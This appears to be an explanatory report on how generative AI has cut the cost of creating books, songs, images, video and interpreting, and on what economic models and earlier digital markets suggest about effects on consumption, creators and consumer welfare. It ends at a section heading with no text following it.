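# Cheap AI-made goods and services, and whether they change mass consumption

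## What has AI made cheap?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, music, video or speech in answer to a request. Over the past few years, it has cut the cost of making many of these to dollars or cents. A synthetic good or service is one whose content or performance comes wholly or largely from generative AI, such as a novel that a language model drafted or a phone call in which a machine interprets between two languages. Anyone with a little money can now make these in bulk, but other people may not read, watch or hear the results, and those who do may not pay for them.

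"Cheap" is a slippery word here, because a song or a book has several costs and AI has cut only some of them.

### Making and copying

A fixed cost, such as the rent on a recording studio, stays the same however many units a producer sells. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as printing and shipping another paperback. First-copy cost is the cost of creating a work before any copies exist. For a book, it covers the author's months of writing, the editing and the design. It is a kind of fixed cost, since the author does the same work however many people read the book.

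Cultural goods have long been expensive to create but cheap to reproduce. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) traces how technology has changed both costs. Photocopiers made books easier to copy, though most books were still cheaper to buy than to photocopy. Computers and the internet then cut the cost of copying and sending a file to nearly zero.

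Copying was already almost free before generative AI arrived. In *Digital Economics*, the economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker list five costs that digital technology lowers: search, replication, transportation, tracking and verification. They don't list the cost of creation, which did fall somewhat because musicians could record on a phone instead of in a studio, but somebody still had to write the song and sing it. AI lowers the cost of that work. The media analyst Doug Shapiro makes the same distinction in *What If All Media is Marketing?*, where he argues that the internet disrupted distribution directly and creators only indirectly, while generative AI disrupts creation itself.

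Cheaper creation does little for the economics of a hit, but a great deal for works with audiences so small that nobody could previously afford to make them. If a work costs F to create and c to deliver to each person, and n people use it, the average cost per person is F/n + c. Suppose a song costs $10,000 to make and one cent per listener to deliver. The average cost is $10.01 per listener with a thousand listeners and two cents with a million. If AI cuts the cost of making the song to $1, the average cost falls to about one cent in both cases, which saves about $10 per listener with a thousand listeners and about one cent with a million.

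(Economists sometimes write that AI lowers the "marginal cost of creation", as de Rassenfosse and colleagues do. They are counting works there, so the extra unit is one more song. Elsewhere the extra unit is one more copy of the same song.)

### One work for many people, one work for one person

The song in that example is made once and sold to many people. When a parent asks for a bedtime story about their own child, the story has only one customer, because nobody else will want it. Each made-to-order work like this is a first copy, so the producer cannot spread the cost of making it across many buyers. Each new work uses computing, which becomes the marginal cost. Before AI, people had to commission this kind of work, such as a portrait or a song for a wedding.

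An interpreter, a tutor or a call-center agent has to do the work again each time, and the main cost of these services has always been that person's paid time. AI replaces that time in each use, so the saving recurs with every hour of interpreting, whereas a song's producer saves only once, when making it. Google charges developers about 3.7 cents a minute for live speech-to-speech translation, or roughly $2.20 an hour.

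The same tool can serve more than one of these purposes. Suno is a company whose software turns a written prompt into a finished song. Some customers make a birthday song for a friend, while others upload their songs to Spotify in the hope of an audience. The first copy costs the same in both cases, but only a customer with an audience can spread that cost over many listeners.

### What things cost now

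AI companies charge for text by the token, a fragment of a word about four characters long. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, start at $50 per million tokens of output. At that price, a 1,000-word article of about 1,500 tokens costs seven or eight cents. Models that reason before they answer use extra tokens, which the customer also pays for. These can multiply the bill several times and still leave it under a dollar.

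*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) puts the price of a 100,000-word manuscript from writers in leading American creative-writing programs at $25,000. The same amount of raw AI text cost $3 from a standard model and between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, from a model given extra training on one author's complete works. Nearly all of the higher cost is for the training, after which another 100,000 words cost $3. However, the writers and models in the study produced excerpts of at most 450 words, so the book-length prices don't include the work of making the text cohere as a novel.

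As of late 2026, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists images from Gemini models at about 3 to 24 cents each, depending on the model and resolution, and a full-length song at 8 cents. Video with sound costs 5 to 40 cents a second at up to 1080p high definition. Video prices have fallen fast. The earlier Veo 2 model cost $30 a minute without sound, according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*, while Google's cheapest Veo model now costs $3 a minute with sound.

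| Product | Before AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, 100,000 words | $25,000 for the manuscript | $3 to $276 for raw text | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| Image | An artist's or photographer's fee; no standard rate | 3 to 24 cents | Google Cloud |
| Song | About $1 million to bring a whole album to market, before cheap digital recording | 8 cents per song | de Rassenfosse and colleagues; Google Cloud |
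| Minute of video with sound | A filming or animation budget; no standard rate | $3 to $24 | Google Cloud |

The "before" column is the less reliable one. Illustrators' and film crews' rates vary so much by job that a single figure would mislead. The album figure needs even more caution because it covers everything needed to bring a record to market, while the 8 cents buys only a sound file. Home recording had also made that figure obsolete for many musicians years before AI. Of the four rows, only the one for books compares roughly similar products, and even its AI price leaves out editing.

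### What is still expensive

Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their figures exclude the human work of steering the model, joining its pieces and editing the result into something publishable. An article that costs eight cents to generate may take an editor an hour to check, and that hour costs hundreds of times as much as the text. For video, Tech.co pointed out that the price per minute holds only for someone who uses the first draft. If one clip in ten is usable, the $3 to $24 in the table becomes $30 to $240, and someone has to watch all ten clips.

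Rights are another cost, and they have raised the price of AI-generated music even though the songs are no harder to generate. In the spring of 2026, Suno sold a $24 monthly plan that covered up to 2,000 songs, or just over a cent each. It had already agreed to limit downloads in a November 2025 settlement with Warner Music, one of the record labels that had sued it. Since September 3, 2026, the basic paid plan, at $8 to $10 a month, has allowed 20 downloads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Subscribers have to download a track before releasing or selling it, and those who use all 20 downloads pay 40 to 50 cents a song. Subscribers to the more expensive plan can still download without limit through Suno's editing software. Suno also told Axios that it shares revenue with rightsholders under its new licenses, but would not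 disclose the terms (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

De Rassenfosse and colleagues give a general reason to expect more of this. When a work costs almost nothing to copy and use, finding its owner and agreeing on terms can make up a substantial part of the total cost.

The computing for one song costs little, but the computing for millions of songs is expensive. In *Suno*, the investment-research firm Sacra estimates that Suno spends several times as much on computing as on staff. This is an outsider's estimate, but it fits a business that generates a new song for each customer request.

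The remaining cost is getting people to notice a book. Traditional publishers paid for marketing and for persuading shops to stock their books, and many books failed anyway. AI can write advertisements, but every publisher can use it, and it doesn't give readers more time to read. As the number of books grows, readers spend more time finding good ones, or platforms spend more to sort books for them. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a formal model in which the noise from additional AI content outweighs the benefit of lower prices if it bothers consumers enough. This result depends on the assumption that more AI content means more noise for everyone, and a good recommendation system might weaken that link.

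### Made, consumed and paid for

Attention does not grow with output, so a count of what exists is a poor guide to what people use. Three measures distinguish what is available from what people use and buy. Catalogue share is the AI-made share of all items on offer or newly released. Consumption share is the AI-made share of what people read, hear, watch or use, measured in units or time. Spending share is the share of consumer spending that goes to AI-made items.

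A hypothetical online shop sells only puzzle books. AI made 600 of its 1,000 titles, so the catalogue share is 60 percent. Customers buy 10,000 copies in a year, including 1,000 copies of AI-made titles, so the consumption share is 10 percent. Human-made books cost $10 and AI-made ones cost $2, so customers spend $90,000 on human-made books and $2,000 on AI-made ones, and the spending share is about 2 percent. The headlines "most puzzle books are now AI-made" and "AI puzzle books earn almost nothing" could both be true of this shop.

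The three figures together don't measure what customers would have done without the AI-made books. Suppose the shop used to sell 9,500 human-made copies a year and now sells 9,000, and nothing else has changed. Then 500 of the AI sales went to people who would otherwise have bought a human-made book. This is crowding out, a fall in human-made work caused by competition from AI-made work. The other 500 are market expansion, purchases that would not otherwise have happened. People now buy about 5 percent more puzzle books than before and spend about 3 percent less on them.

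Two ideas from economics help interpret such a result. Elasticity of demand measures how strongly buying responds to price. It is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. If the price halves and people buy less than twice as much, total spending falls. A separate measure, the elasticity of substitution, describes how readily buyers switch between two kinds of product when one becomes relatively cheaper. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $6 for a $2 puzzle book gains $4 of surplus. Someone who makes a free picture worth 50 cents to them gains 50 cents of surplus, which doesn't appear in sales figures.

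### What people expect to happen

Some writers expect cheap content to dominate the market. The legal scholar Zachary Catanzaro describes the cost of automated production falling toward zero and the resulting oversupply becoming a perfect substitute for human-made work, so buyers would take whichever is cheaper. The US Copyright Office, quoted by Chakrabarty and colleagues, gives the example that if thousands of AI-made romance novels are put on the market, people will probably buy fewer human-made ones. Shapiro thinks that if creation costs fall as far as distribution costs did, most content will stop being profitable, whoever makes it, and the money will move to what remains scarce, such as live events and merchandise.

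Others expect most people not to notice the many new AI-made songs and books. People already had far more than they could get through in a lifetime, so another million that they never come across makes no difference to them. Subscribers to a music service also pay the same each month whichever songs they play, so when AI makes songs cheaper to produce, listeners get no discount and have no new reason to switch to AI-made ones. This argument about price is weaker for a shop where an AI-made book costs $2 and a human-written one costs $10.

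A milder expectation is that AI adds new uses alongside the old ones. The economist Jon Murphy, writing for Econlib in August 2025, notes that people buy more of a thing when its price falls. They meet their most valued uses first and turn to low-value ones, such as jokes, when the price nears zero. Murphy's examples are a cartoon of a bowling team and a picture of Adam Smith and David Hume at lunch, neither of which would have justified hiring an artist. Murphy expects people to keep hiring humans for commissions that matter more, partly because it is easier to explain to a human what you want.

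The part of the argument about jokes looks solid however good the software is. The part about commissions depends on the software's quality, which has improved since the argument was made. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as better at following a company's voice, templates and design standards. If such improvements continue, people will use AI for some of the work they now commission, including work from artists who had been safe from replacement.

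Sales data can help distinguish these expectations. If AI content is taking over, its share of consumption should rise toward its share of the catalogue while human-made work loses buyers. If people are ignoring it, only its catalogue share will rise. New uses are much harder to see. The bowling-team cartoon was never listed in a catalogue or sold, so all three measures could stay the same while millions of people made pictures for themselves.

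## What does economics predict when making a product becomes nearly free?

When products become cheaper to create, consumers benefit mainly from new products, and much less from lower prices on old ones. A publisher prices a finished book by what readers will pay and what one more copy costs. The money already spent on writing and editing affects neither, so the publisher has no reason to cut the prices of existing books when new ones become cheaper to produce. But the publisher can now profitably publish books that would have lost money before. Services such as interpreting are different, because AI cuts the cost of every hour sold and competing sellers can lower their prices immediately.

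When books, songs and pictures become cheaper to make, economics predicts that more people will make them. The newcomers change the mix of good and bad work, and people choose from a larger catalogue, which leaves them better or worse off. The early effects are fairly safe to predict, but the later ones depend on how similar the new works are to the old ones and how hard it is for people to find what they want.

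### More makers, less for each

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) assumes that people write a book if they expect to get more out of it than they put in. AI reduces what they have to put in, so more people write one.

How many more depends on the audience. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, gives a formula that has software in mind but applies just as well to songs. Consumers have a fixed amount of attention, A. Each unit of attention earns a maker p, and each product costs k to create. The pull of doing something else equals that of z products. If all products are equally attractive, each of B makers gets A/(B + z) of the attention. New makers keep arriving until earnings only just cover the cost:

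p × A/(B + z) = k, which gives B = pA/k − z

Suppose all the attention in a market is worth $1 million a year and z is 50. When a product costs $10,000 to create, the market has room for 50 makers, who take in $10,000 each. When the cost falls to $100, it has room for 9,950 makers, who take in $100 each. Makers break even in both cases. Works multiply faster than demand, so each one takes in less, an effect called dilution. A bigger audience doesn't help the makers, because it attracts newcomers until each maker again takes in $100.

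In this example, the makers' combined revenue rises from $500,000 to $995,000 because the new products draw people away from everything else they might do. This result is hard to believe, and it follows from assuming that the 9,950th product is just as appealing as the first and just as different from the rest.

Catovic also considers a version of the model in which products differ in quality and popular ones gain users because they are popular. A few products then get most of the attention. Apple's App Store shows a similar pattern. Close to a quarter of its roughly 1.9 million apps have fewer than 100 downloads, and the top 1 percent of publishers that earn money take about 94 percent of US revenue. These figures fit the model, but they would fit any theory in which popularity attracts more users, and they don't show that cheaper creation caused the concentration.

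Some makers don't need to break even. Reimers and Waldfogel count the pleasure of producing a book as a reward, as well as the revenue. Someone who enjoys having a novel on sale will publish it at a small loss, so entry can continue past the point where the formula predicts it will stop, and average earnings can fall below even the new, low cost.

### Cheaper lottery tickets

If each newcomer earns next to nothing, readers might seem to gain next to nothing as well. Whether they do depends on how well anyone can tell in advance which works people will like. (Economists in this field use "quality" for whatever makes people buy or use a thing. It measures appeal, so a trashy bestseller has high quality.)

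Suppose a publisher has 1,000 manuscripts, ten of which would become hits. It could afford to publish 100 of them at the old production cost and can afford 300 at the new, lower cost. If its editors can spot hits, all ten are among the first 100 books, and the extra 200 contain none. If its editors are guessing, the first 100 contain one hit on average, and the extra 200 contain two more. Lower production costs therefore benefit readers far more when editors are guessing, because each additional book is as likely to be a hit as the earlier ones.

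Aguiar and Waldfogel's *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2016) estimates the size of this effect for recorded music, where technological change tripled the number of new products between 2000 and 2008. It compares two ways of tripling the choice. If the industry adds works in order of how well they turn out, the additions are all minor. If it adds them in order of how well it expects them to do, some do much better than expected, and the gain in consumer surplus is much larger, perhaps by more than ten times. That multiple comes from a model and depends on how good the industry's forecasts are, but the direction is hard to dispute because so many of the industry's confident bets fail.

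The music result may not apply to AI. Cheap recording and online distribution brought in more human songwriters, so the new songs had much the same chance of success as the old ones. AI changes the work itself, and if its books are reliably mediocre, making more of them won't produce a success.

### Worse on average, better at number 100

Reimers and Waldfogel consider what can happen when the number of works and their quality both change. If the number of books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the spread of quality stays the same, the average book is as good as before, but the 100th-best book is better because it now ranks above 1,900 others instead of 900. If the number stays the same and average quality falls, books at every rank get worse. If the number rises and average quality falls, the 100th-best book could be better or worse than before.

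Suppose book quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number of books then rises from 1,000 to 5,000, and average quality drops by half a standard deviation.

| | 1,000 books, average 0 | 5,000 books, average −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average book | 0 | −0.5 |
| Book that beats 90 percent of the others | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 100th-best book | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| 10th-best book | 2.33 | 2.38 |

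A reader who picks a book at random does worse than before, but one who looks only at the 100 best does better, because the 100th-best book is now in the top 2 percent of a weaker field instead of the top 10 percent of a stronger one. The improvement shrinks toward the top, and the few best books are no better than they were. At the far end of a bell curve, books are so rare that a small drop in average quality removes more of them than a fivefold increase in the total number of books adds.

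Reimers and Waldfogel use the same fivefold increase and half-point drop, with the number of books growing from 200,000 to a million, and report that the 200th-best book gets better. With those numbers, it gets slightly worse, falling from 3.09 to 3.04, and the improvement starts at about the 740th-best book. Their general point still holds, but for good books a little further down the list, not for the most popular ones.

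It also depends on the new books varying a lot. Suppose instead that 4,000 AI books join the same 1,000 original books, and that the AI books have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.3. The best AI book would score about 0.5 and rank around 300th, so the top 100 would not change even though the catalogue would be five times as long.

### Choosing from the longer list

To get from a list of works to what people pick, economists often use a logit model. Each work has an appeal, δ, that is the same for everyone, and each person adds a random liking of their own. The work's weight is exp(δ), and the outside option, which means choosing none of the works, has a weight of 1. A work's share of choices is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. Consumer surplus per person is proportional to the logarithm of that total:

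surplus ∝ ln(1 + Σ exp(δ))

If a market has 100 human works with a weight of 0.01 each, their total weight is 1, the same as the outside option's, so they get 50 percent of choices. If 900 AI works then enter with a weight of 0.0005 each, each is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as a human work. Together they add 0.45, which raises the market's total weight from 2 to 2.45.

AI works now make up 90 percent of the catalogue and get 0.45/2.45, or 18.4 percent, of choices. Human works and the outside option of choosing nothing each fall from 50 to 40.8 percent. Half of the AI works' share therefore comes from crowding out human works, and half comes from market expansion, as people who would otherwise have chosen nothing now choose an AI work. Surplus rises 29 percent, from ln 2 to ln 2.45.

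That even split follows from how the model treats people's tastes, and it would be the same whatever the AI works were like. In a plain logit, how much a person likes one romance novel is unrelated to how much they like the next. A new novel therefore draws people from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's share, whether it is another novel or a walk in the park. Real romance readers are much more likely to give up another romance than a walk.

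A nested logit corrects this by putting similar things in a group. Each person has a liking for the group as a whole as well as for each work in it, and a number between 0 and 1, σ, describes how strongly a person's likings within the group go together. At 0, the model is a plain logit. Near 1, the works are almost interchangeable. The surplus formula becomes:

surplus ∝ ln(1 + (Σ exp(δ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ))

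In this example, all 1,000 works are in one group and σ is 0.8. The human works still start with 50 percent of choices, and someone choosing within the group is still 20 times as likely to pick a given human work as a given AI work. The sum inside the group rises from 1 to 1.45, as before, but the formula then raises it to the power of 0.2, which reduces 1.45 to 1.077. The group's share of choices therefore rises only from 50 to 51.9 percent. AI works get 16.1 percent, of which 14.2 points come from human works and 1.9 are new. Surplus rises by 5.5 percent.

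The same calculation for other values of σ gives the following, with small rounding differences:

| Correlation within the group (σ) | AI works' share of choices | Points taken from human works | New points | Rise in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain logit) | 18.4% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 29% |
| 0.443 | 17.1% | 12.0 | 5.2 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 16.1% | 14.2 | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| Almost 1 | 15.5% | 15.5 | 0 | 0% |

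The correlation matters so much because it affects whether new works attract people who had chosen nothing. When works are much alike, these people have already turned down 100 similar ones, and another 900 will seldom change their minds. People who already read switch easily to a new work because they like the kind and give up little, but they also gain little because the new work is so similar to the old one. When works are very different from each other, each new one may appeal to anyone, including people who had found nothing they liked.

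The AI works' share barely changes from one row to the next. Excluding people who choose nothing, it is 31 percent in every row. A consumption share of 31 percent is therefore consistent with either a large gain for readers or no gain.

The 0.443 in the table is the value Reimers and Waldfogel use for books, taken from one of their earlier studies. The newest revision of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, finds that AI books have raised consumer surplus only modestly. AI books may well be more alike than the human books behind that 0.443, in which case the right value for them is higher. Deciding which products belong in the same group is also a judgment. A bedtime story about the reader's own child may compete more with a board game than with a published picture book. If so, it belongs in a different group from picture books and takes few sales from human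 authors.

Raising the number of AI works tenfold, to 9,000, would widen the difference. The plain logit then gives a 170 percent rise in surplus, because each dull title adds another random chance of pleasing someone. With σ at 0.8, surplus rises by 27 percent while human works drop to less than 11 percent of choices, so large numbers of weak works can take most of a market without making its customers much happier.

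All of this assumes that the 100 human works stay on the list. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv and found that those who drew characters with more AI competition cut their uploads more. In the worked example, the 900 AI works weigh as much as 45 human ones. If 45 of the 100 human works disappeared, consumers would be only as well off as before the AI works were added, whatever the value of σ. If more disappeared, they would be worse off.

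### When a longer list makes people worse off

In both kinds of logit model, adding a work can never make a consumer worse off, because people can ignore what they don't want without any effort. In practice, they have to look through the works they don't want to find the ones they do.

Suppose a buyer needs a picture and inspects works one at a time, in random order. A human work suits the buyer half the time and an AI work one time in 40, which keeps the ratio of 20 to 1. With 100 human works, the buyer needs to inspect two on average. After 900 AI works are added, only about 72 of the 1,000 works are suitable, and the average rises to about 14. If each inspection takes ten cents' worth of effort and a suitable picture is worth a dollar, the buyer used to come out 80 cents ahead and now has no reason to start looking. By contrast, the benefit of a similar increase in AI works was 29 percent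 in the plain logit.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) models an image marketplace with this kind of random search. Prices are fixed, and buyers decide whether a visit is worth the effort. They care about variety, which AI increases, and average quality, which AI may lower. The market can therefore grow even if AI pictures are somewhat worse than human ones, as long as the extra variety attracts more buyers than the lower average quality drives away. If AI pictures are much worse, buyers leave and the market shrinks. If they are better on average, buyers get both more variety and higher quality, and human artists may drop out. The platform's technology for matching buyers with pictures also affects whether the market grows or shrinks.

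Few people shop at random. They search by keyword, read reviews, follow authors they know and look at whatever the platform ranks first. A filter that hid the AI works would bring the buyer in the example back to two looks.

App stores had a crowding problem before generative AI. Ershov (2024), in *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets*, used a redesign of part of the Android store as a natural experiment and found that adding more apps directly reduced downloads and usage per app. The redesign also drew in new apps in the long run. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, crowding cut consumers' gains nearly in half, so consumers still came out ahead. Ershov writes that platforms can reduce crowding, for instance with more categories or better predictions of what people want.

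The gloomiest formal model is *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, by Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang. A person who buys something of quality q at price p gets this much out of it:

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here θ is how much the person cares about quality, D is the amount of AI content, β is how much clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. The last term is a penalty for "information pollution" that applies to every buyer, even one who buys a human work, but not to people who buy nothing. If β is high enough, the spread of cheap AI content drives away the people who care most about quality, and total welfare falls.

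Zhang and Zhang assume this penalty and do not measure it. Their model applies it in full even to a fan who goes straight to a favorite author's new book and encounters no clutter. The result depends on applying the penalty to human works as well as AI works. If it applied only to AI works in the earlier logit example, consumers could never end up worse off than before AI arrived, since they could always choose the human works. The model's proposed remedy, a reliable label for human-made work, would shrink or remove the penalty for anyone who shopped among labeled works.

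Zhang and Zhang also chose the size of the penalty, β. They set it at 2.0, a value "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning welfare that first rises and then falls as AI content spreads. Yet in their baseline, total welfare rises by 261 percent as the share of consumers who buy anything goes from 14.4 to 48.2 percent. Welfare falls only in runs with a higher β. Their headline figure of a 72.3 percent fall in the average price also can't be right. In their own table, the price of human works falls from 2.32 to 2.00, and AI works sell at 1.10. Weighted by sales, the average price falls by about 42 percent, and it would fall by only 53 percent if all the works sold were AI-made.

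Other settings in the model predetermine what happens to human creators. The model caps AI quality at 65 percent of the human level, so the top end of the market is always left to human creators. That assumption was debatable in late 2025 and is harder to defend now. Zhang and Zhang also searched for settings under which some human creators survive, so the 18 percent survival rate in their simulation is not a forecast.

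Congestion is still worth taking seriously, and it is a much more plausible threat when the new works are close copies of existing ones. In the earlier example, suppose the 100 human works alone give the average person $10 of surplus each time they choose, and adding 900 AI works makes every purchase more of a chore. In the plain logit, the added hassle would have to be equivalent to losing $5.36 per purchase to cancel the benefit of the extra choice. With σ at 0.8, which makes the works closer substitutes, $1.07 would be enough.

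### Hours in the day

People also need time to enjoy what they find. MediaPost's *'Creator' Content Now 26% Of Time Spent With TV/Video* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Media Dynamics that people aged two and over spend 6.7 hours a day on television and video across all platforms. For someone who sleeps eight hours, that is about two-fifths of the waking day. Some of it presumably plays in the background, but people don't have time to double the total, however much video AI produces.

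App use seems to have a similar limit. According to Catovic, the average smartphone user opens about 10 apps a day and 30 a month, and those numbers have held steady for years while the supply of apps kept growing.

AI's share of people's time can grow even if their total time is limited. The 26 percent in MediaPost's headline goes to "creator" content, roughly the video that individuals make for online platforms. Viewers could have spent that time watching studio work, and AI video could take time from both. But the limit does rule out much market expansion. The more of their free time people already give to a medium, the more its new works have to take time from existing ones.

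A low price also matters less when a product takes a long time to use. Suppose a film costs $4 to rent and takes two hours, and the viewer values an hour at $10. Counting that time, the film costs $24, and making it free lowers the total by only a sixth. A birthday card with a custom drawing takes a few seconds to look at, so nearly all of its cost is the artist's fee, and AI can remove almost all of that. On this reasoning, cheap creation should change people's habits most for things that are quick to take in and used to be expensive to commission, such as pictures, jokes and short songs, and least for novels and films, where a bad choice wastes hours.

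### Tastes that nobody served

One argument against the worries about clutter is that people want many things nobody has ever made for them. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025) use it in *Why Slop Matters* to defend "slop", the usual insult for mass-produced AI content. They accept that the world has plenty of content overall, but argue that any one person would eagerly watch or read things that don't exist because the audience is too small to pay for them. Their examples include a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon. Videos of people dancing are everywhere, but viewers value one differently if it stars a member of their family.

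If each fan would pay $5, a song that costs $10,000 to make needs 2,000 fans to cover its cost, and a song that costs $1 needs one. Nobody knows how much demand there is for songs that would attract between one and 2,000 fans, because no market has tested it.

Niche works can also be worth more than their small share of choices suggests. In the logit example, each AI work has a weight of 0.0005. That could describe a bland work that appeals very slightly to everyone, or a work that one person in 2,000 likes as much as all 100 human works put together and nobody else wants. If the 900 AI works are all of the second kind and each has different fans, 45 percent of people find one they like that much. Their surplus rises by 58 percent and everyone else's stays the same, for an average gain of 26 percent. In the nested example, near-copies also made up 90 percent of the catalogue, but they raised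 surplus by 5.5 percent.

Kommers and colleagues have no data on which kind is more common. They ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value, but its spread is weak evidence of demand. When a work costs a few cents to make, it is profitable to release thousands in the hope that one catches on, and the catalogue fills up whether or not anyone wants the rest. Their stronger argument is that critics have misjudged popular taste before. In 1939, the art critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch. The songs are now known as the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has a museum.

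Niche works are also most at risk from clutter, since a work that appeals to one person in 2,000 is useless if those people never find it. Making works on request avoids the problem. A parent who asks for a story about their child doesn't have to search for it, and the story doesn't add to what other readers have to sort through unless the parent publishes it.

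## What happened when earlier digital goods became cheap?

From the late 1990s to the 2010s, the internet, home computers and smartphones made it much cheaper to record a song, publish a book or shoot a film and get it to an audience. More people did so, as theory predicts, and some newcomers had bestsellers. Consumers gained from the extra variety, though some estimates of that gain in dollars are surprisingly small. How people paid also changed, most of all in music, where revenue collapsed and then recovered in another form.

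### More songs and surprise hits

The online database MusicBrainz lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007 (Waldfogel 2017, *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*). Other counts show new releases roughly tripling in the 2000s. The number of new American feature films rose from about 500 in 1990 to nearly 3,000 in 2010, although not all went on sale.

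Waldfogel judged the quality of the new music by comparing how much people used songs from different years, adjusting for the listeners that songs lose as they age. Music released after 1999 did better on both radio airplay and sales awards than music from the 1990s had at the same age. An index built from critics' "best of" lists stayed flat. None of the three measures shows the decline that record companies had warned of.

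Many of the successes came from outside the big companies. Independent record labels, which often signed artists the major labels had turned down, raised their share of top-selling albums from about 12 to 35 percent between 2000 and 2010. Independent films doubled their share of box-office and DVD revenue, to about 40 percent, between 2000 and 2012. Waldfogel assumes these works would not have reached the public at the old costs. That probably overstates the effect of lower costs, since independent labels existed before the internet and the majors may have signed fewer acts as their income fell. But the big companies had clearly been turning down work that people wanted.

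Aguiar and Waldfogel put a value on these surprises in the 2018 version of their study. Their data cover nearly four million songs sold as downloads in 17 countries. They predicted the appeal of each song released in the United States in 2011 from facts known before release, such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the label. The predictions explained only about a third of the variation. They then removed two-thirds of that year's new songs, to undo the tripling, and calculated the loss to consumers. Consumers would have lost $0.5 million of surplus if the songs removed were the ones that turned out least popular, but $10.1 million, about 20 times as much, if they were the ones that had looked least promising, because some of those became hits.

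The ratio hardly depends on how closely songs compete, but it would have dropped from about 20 to 8 if the predictions had explained 43 percent of the variation instead of 32. A record executive who has heard the song presumably has more information than a database contains, so 20 looks like the high end.

Even counting the extra songs from every year since 2000, the benefit was about $43 million in 2011, or 0.6 percent of the $7 billion in recorded-music sales that year, which is tiny for a country the size of the United States. Without those songs, consumers could still have chosen from more than two million other tracks, so most would have found something else they liked. The estimate assumes that sellers priced songs to earn as much as possible. If Apple kept prices lower to sell more iPods, the true benefit was larger.

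In the model, the cost of releasing a song had to fall about a hundredfold, from roughly $1,800 to $19, for the number of new songs to triple.

### Cheap e-books

Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in 2007, and authors could soon upload a manuscript and sell it around the world without an agent or publisher. The number of new self-published titles rose from about 85,000 in 2008 to almost 400,000 in 2012. None of the bestsellers in 2007 had begun as self-published works, but more than 10 percent had in 2014, according to Waldfogel's earlier work with the economist Imke Reimers. In romance, the share passed 40 percent. Fortune (2016) credits self-publishing with *Fifty Shades of Grey* and with the book behind the film *The Martian*.

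Self-published authors took a smaller share of the money than of the bestseller lists. Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, cites figures from the research firm Enders Analysis showing that self-published books on a list of 100 top-selling e-books cost $2.41 on average, while the others cost $6.23. At those prices, if self-published books made up 10 percent of copies sold, they would bring in about 4 percent of the revenue.

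Almost two-thirds of the self-published bestsellers on that list were romance or erotica. Enders described self-publishing as a separate market whose readers read many books, enjoy long series, and care more about price than about an author's reputation. If that is right, many of these sales expanded the market, and self-publishing took fewer readers from traditional publishers than the bestseller lists suggest.

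Readers of other books also gained. *Storming the gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015) found that lower marginal costs had cut book prices by 10 to 15 percent in four years, worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year to consumers. That is far more than the $43 million from extra songs, even allowing for the different methods and markets. Unlike cheaper writing, e-books save publishers money on every copy, which lets them lower the prices of existing books.

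Authors who self-published still needed much of the work a publisher does. Fortune found a growing industry selling them editing, design, marketing and publicity, so authors were paying some of the costs a publisher would have covered.

### From buying songs to streaming them

A listener who buys downloads pays about a dollar to own each song. On a streaming service such as Spotify, the next song costs nothing extra, whether the listener pays a monthly fee or listens to advertisements.

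In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) measured how taking up Spotify changed people's listening. They used data from a recommendation service that logs what its members play across many devices and programs. They matched 448 people who took up Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with 448 who had similar habits but did not, and compared the changes in the two groups' listening.

| Change after taking up Spotify | First two weeks | Up to about six months | After that |
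|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played, all platforms | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Songs played on iTunes | −21% | −27% | −28% |
| Different artists heard per week | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different genres heard per week | +43% | +23% | +22% |

Some of the Spotify listening replaced listening on iTunes, but much of it was new. Music listening can grow more than film or television viewing because people can play music while they work or cook. But part of the increase may be listening that previously went unrecorded, such as listening to the car radio.

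New Spotify users also tried more unfamiliar music. Before they joined, about 15 percent of the artists they heard each week were ones they had never played before. That share jumped by 14 percentage points at first and was still 3 points higher after six months. They went back to fewer of these new artists, but their favorite new song got more plays, relative to their overall favorite, than new favorites had before they joined. Free sampling helps listeners much as cheap production helps publishers who can't spot hits, because trying more things turns up a better favorite even though most of the extra tries fail.

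The people studied were keen listeners who had signed up for music recommendations. Their average age was 22, and about three-quarters were male. They also chose when to join Spotify, and some may have joined because they were getting more interested in music. Datta and colleagues tested whether the two groups were already diverging before anyone joined, and found no sign of it. That makes the direction of the effect fairly convincing, but the 49 percent may not hold for the average subscriber.

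### Finding an app

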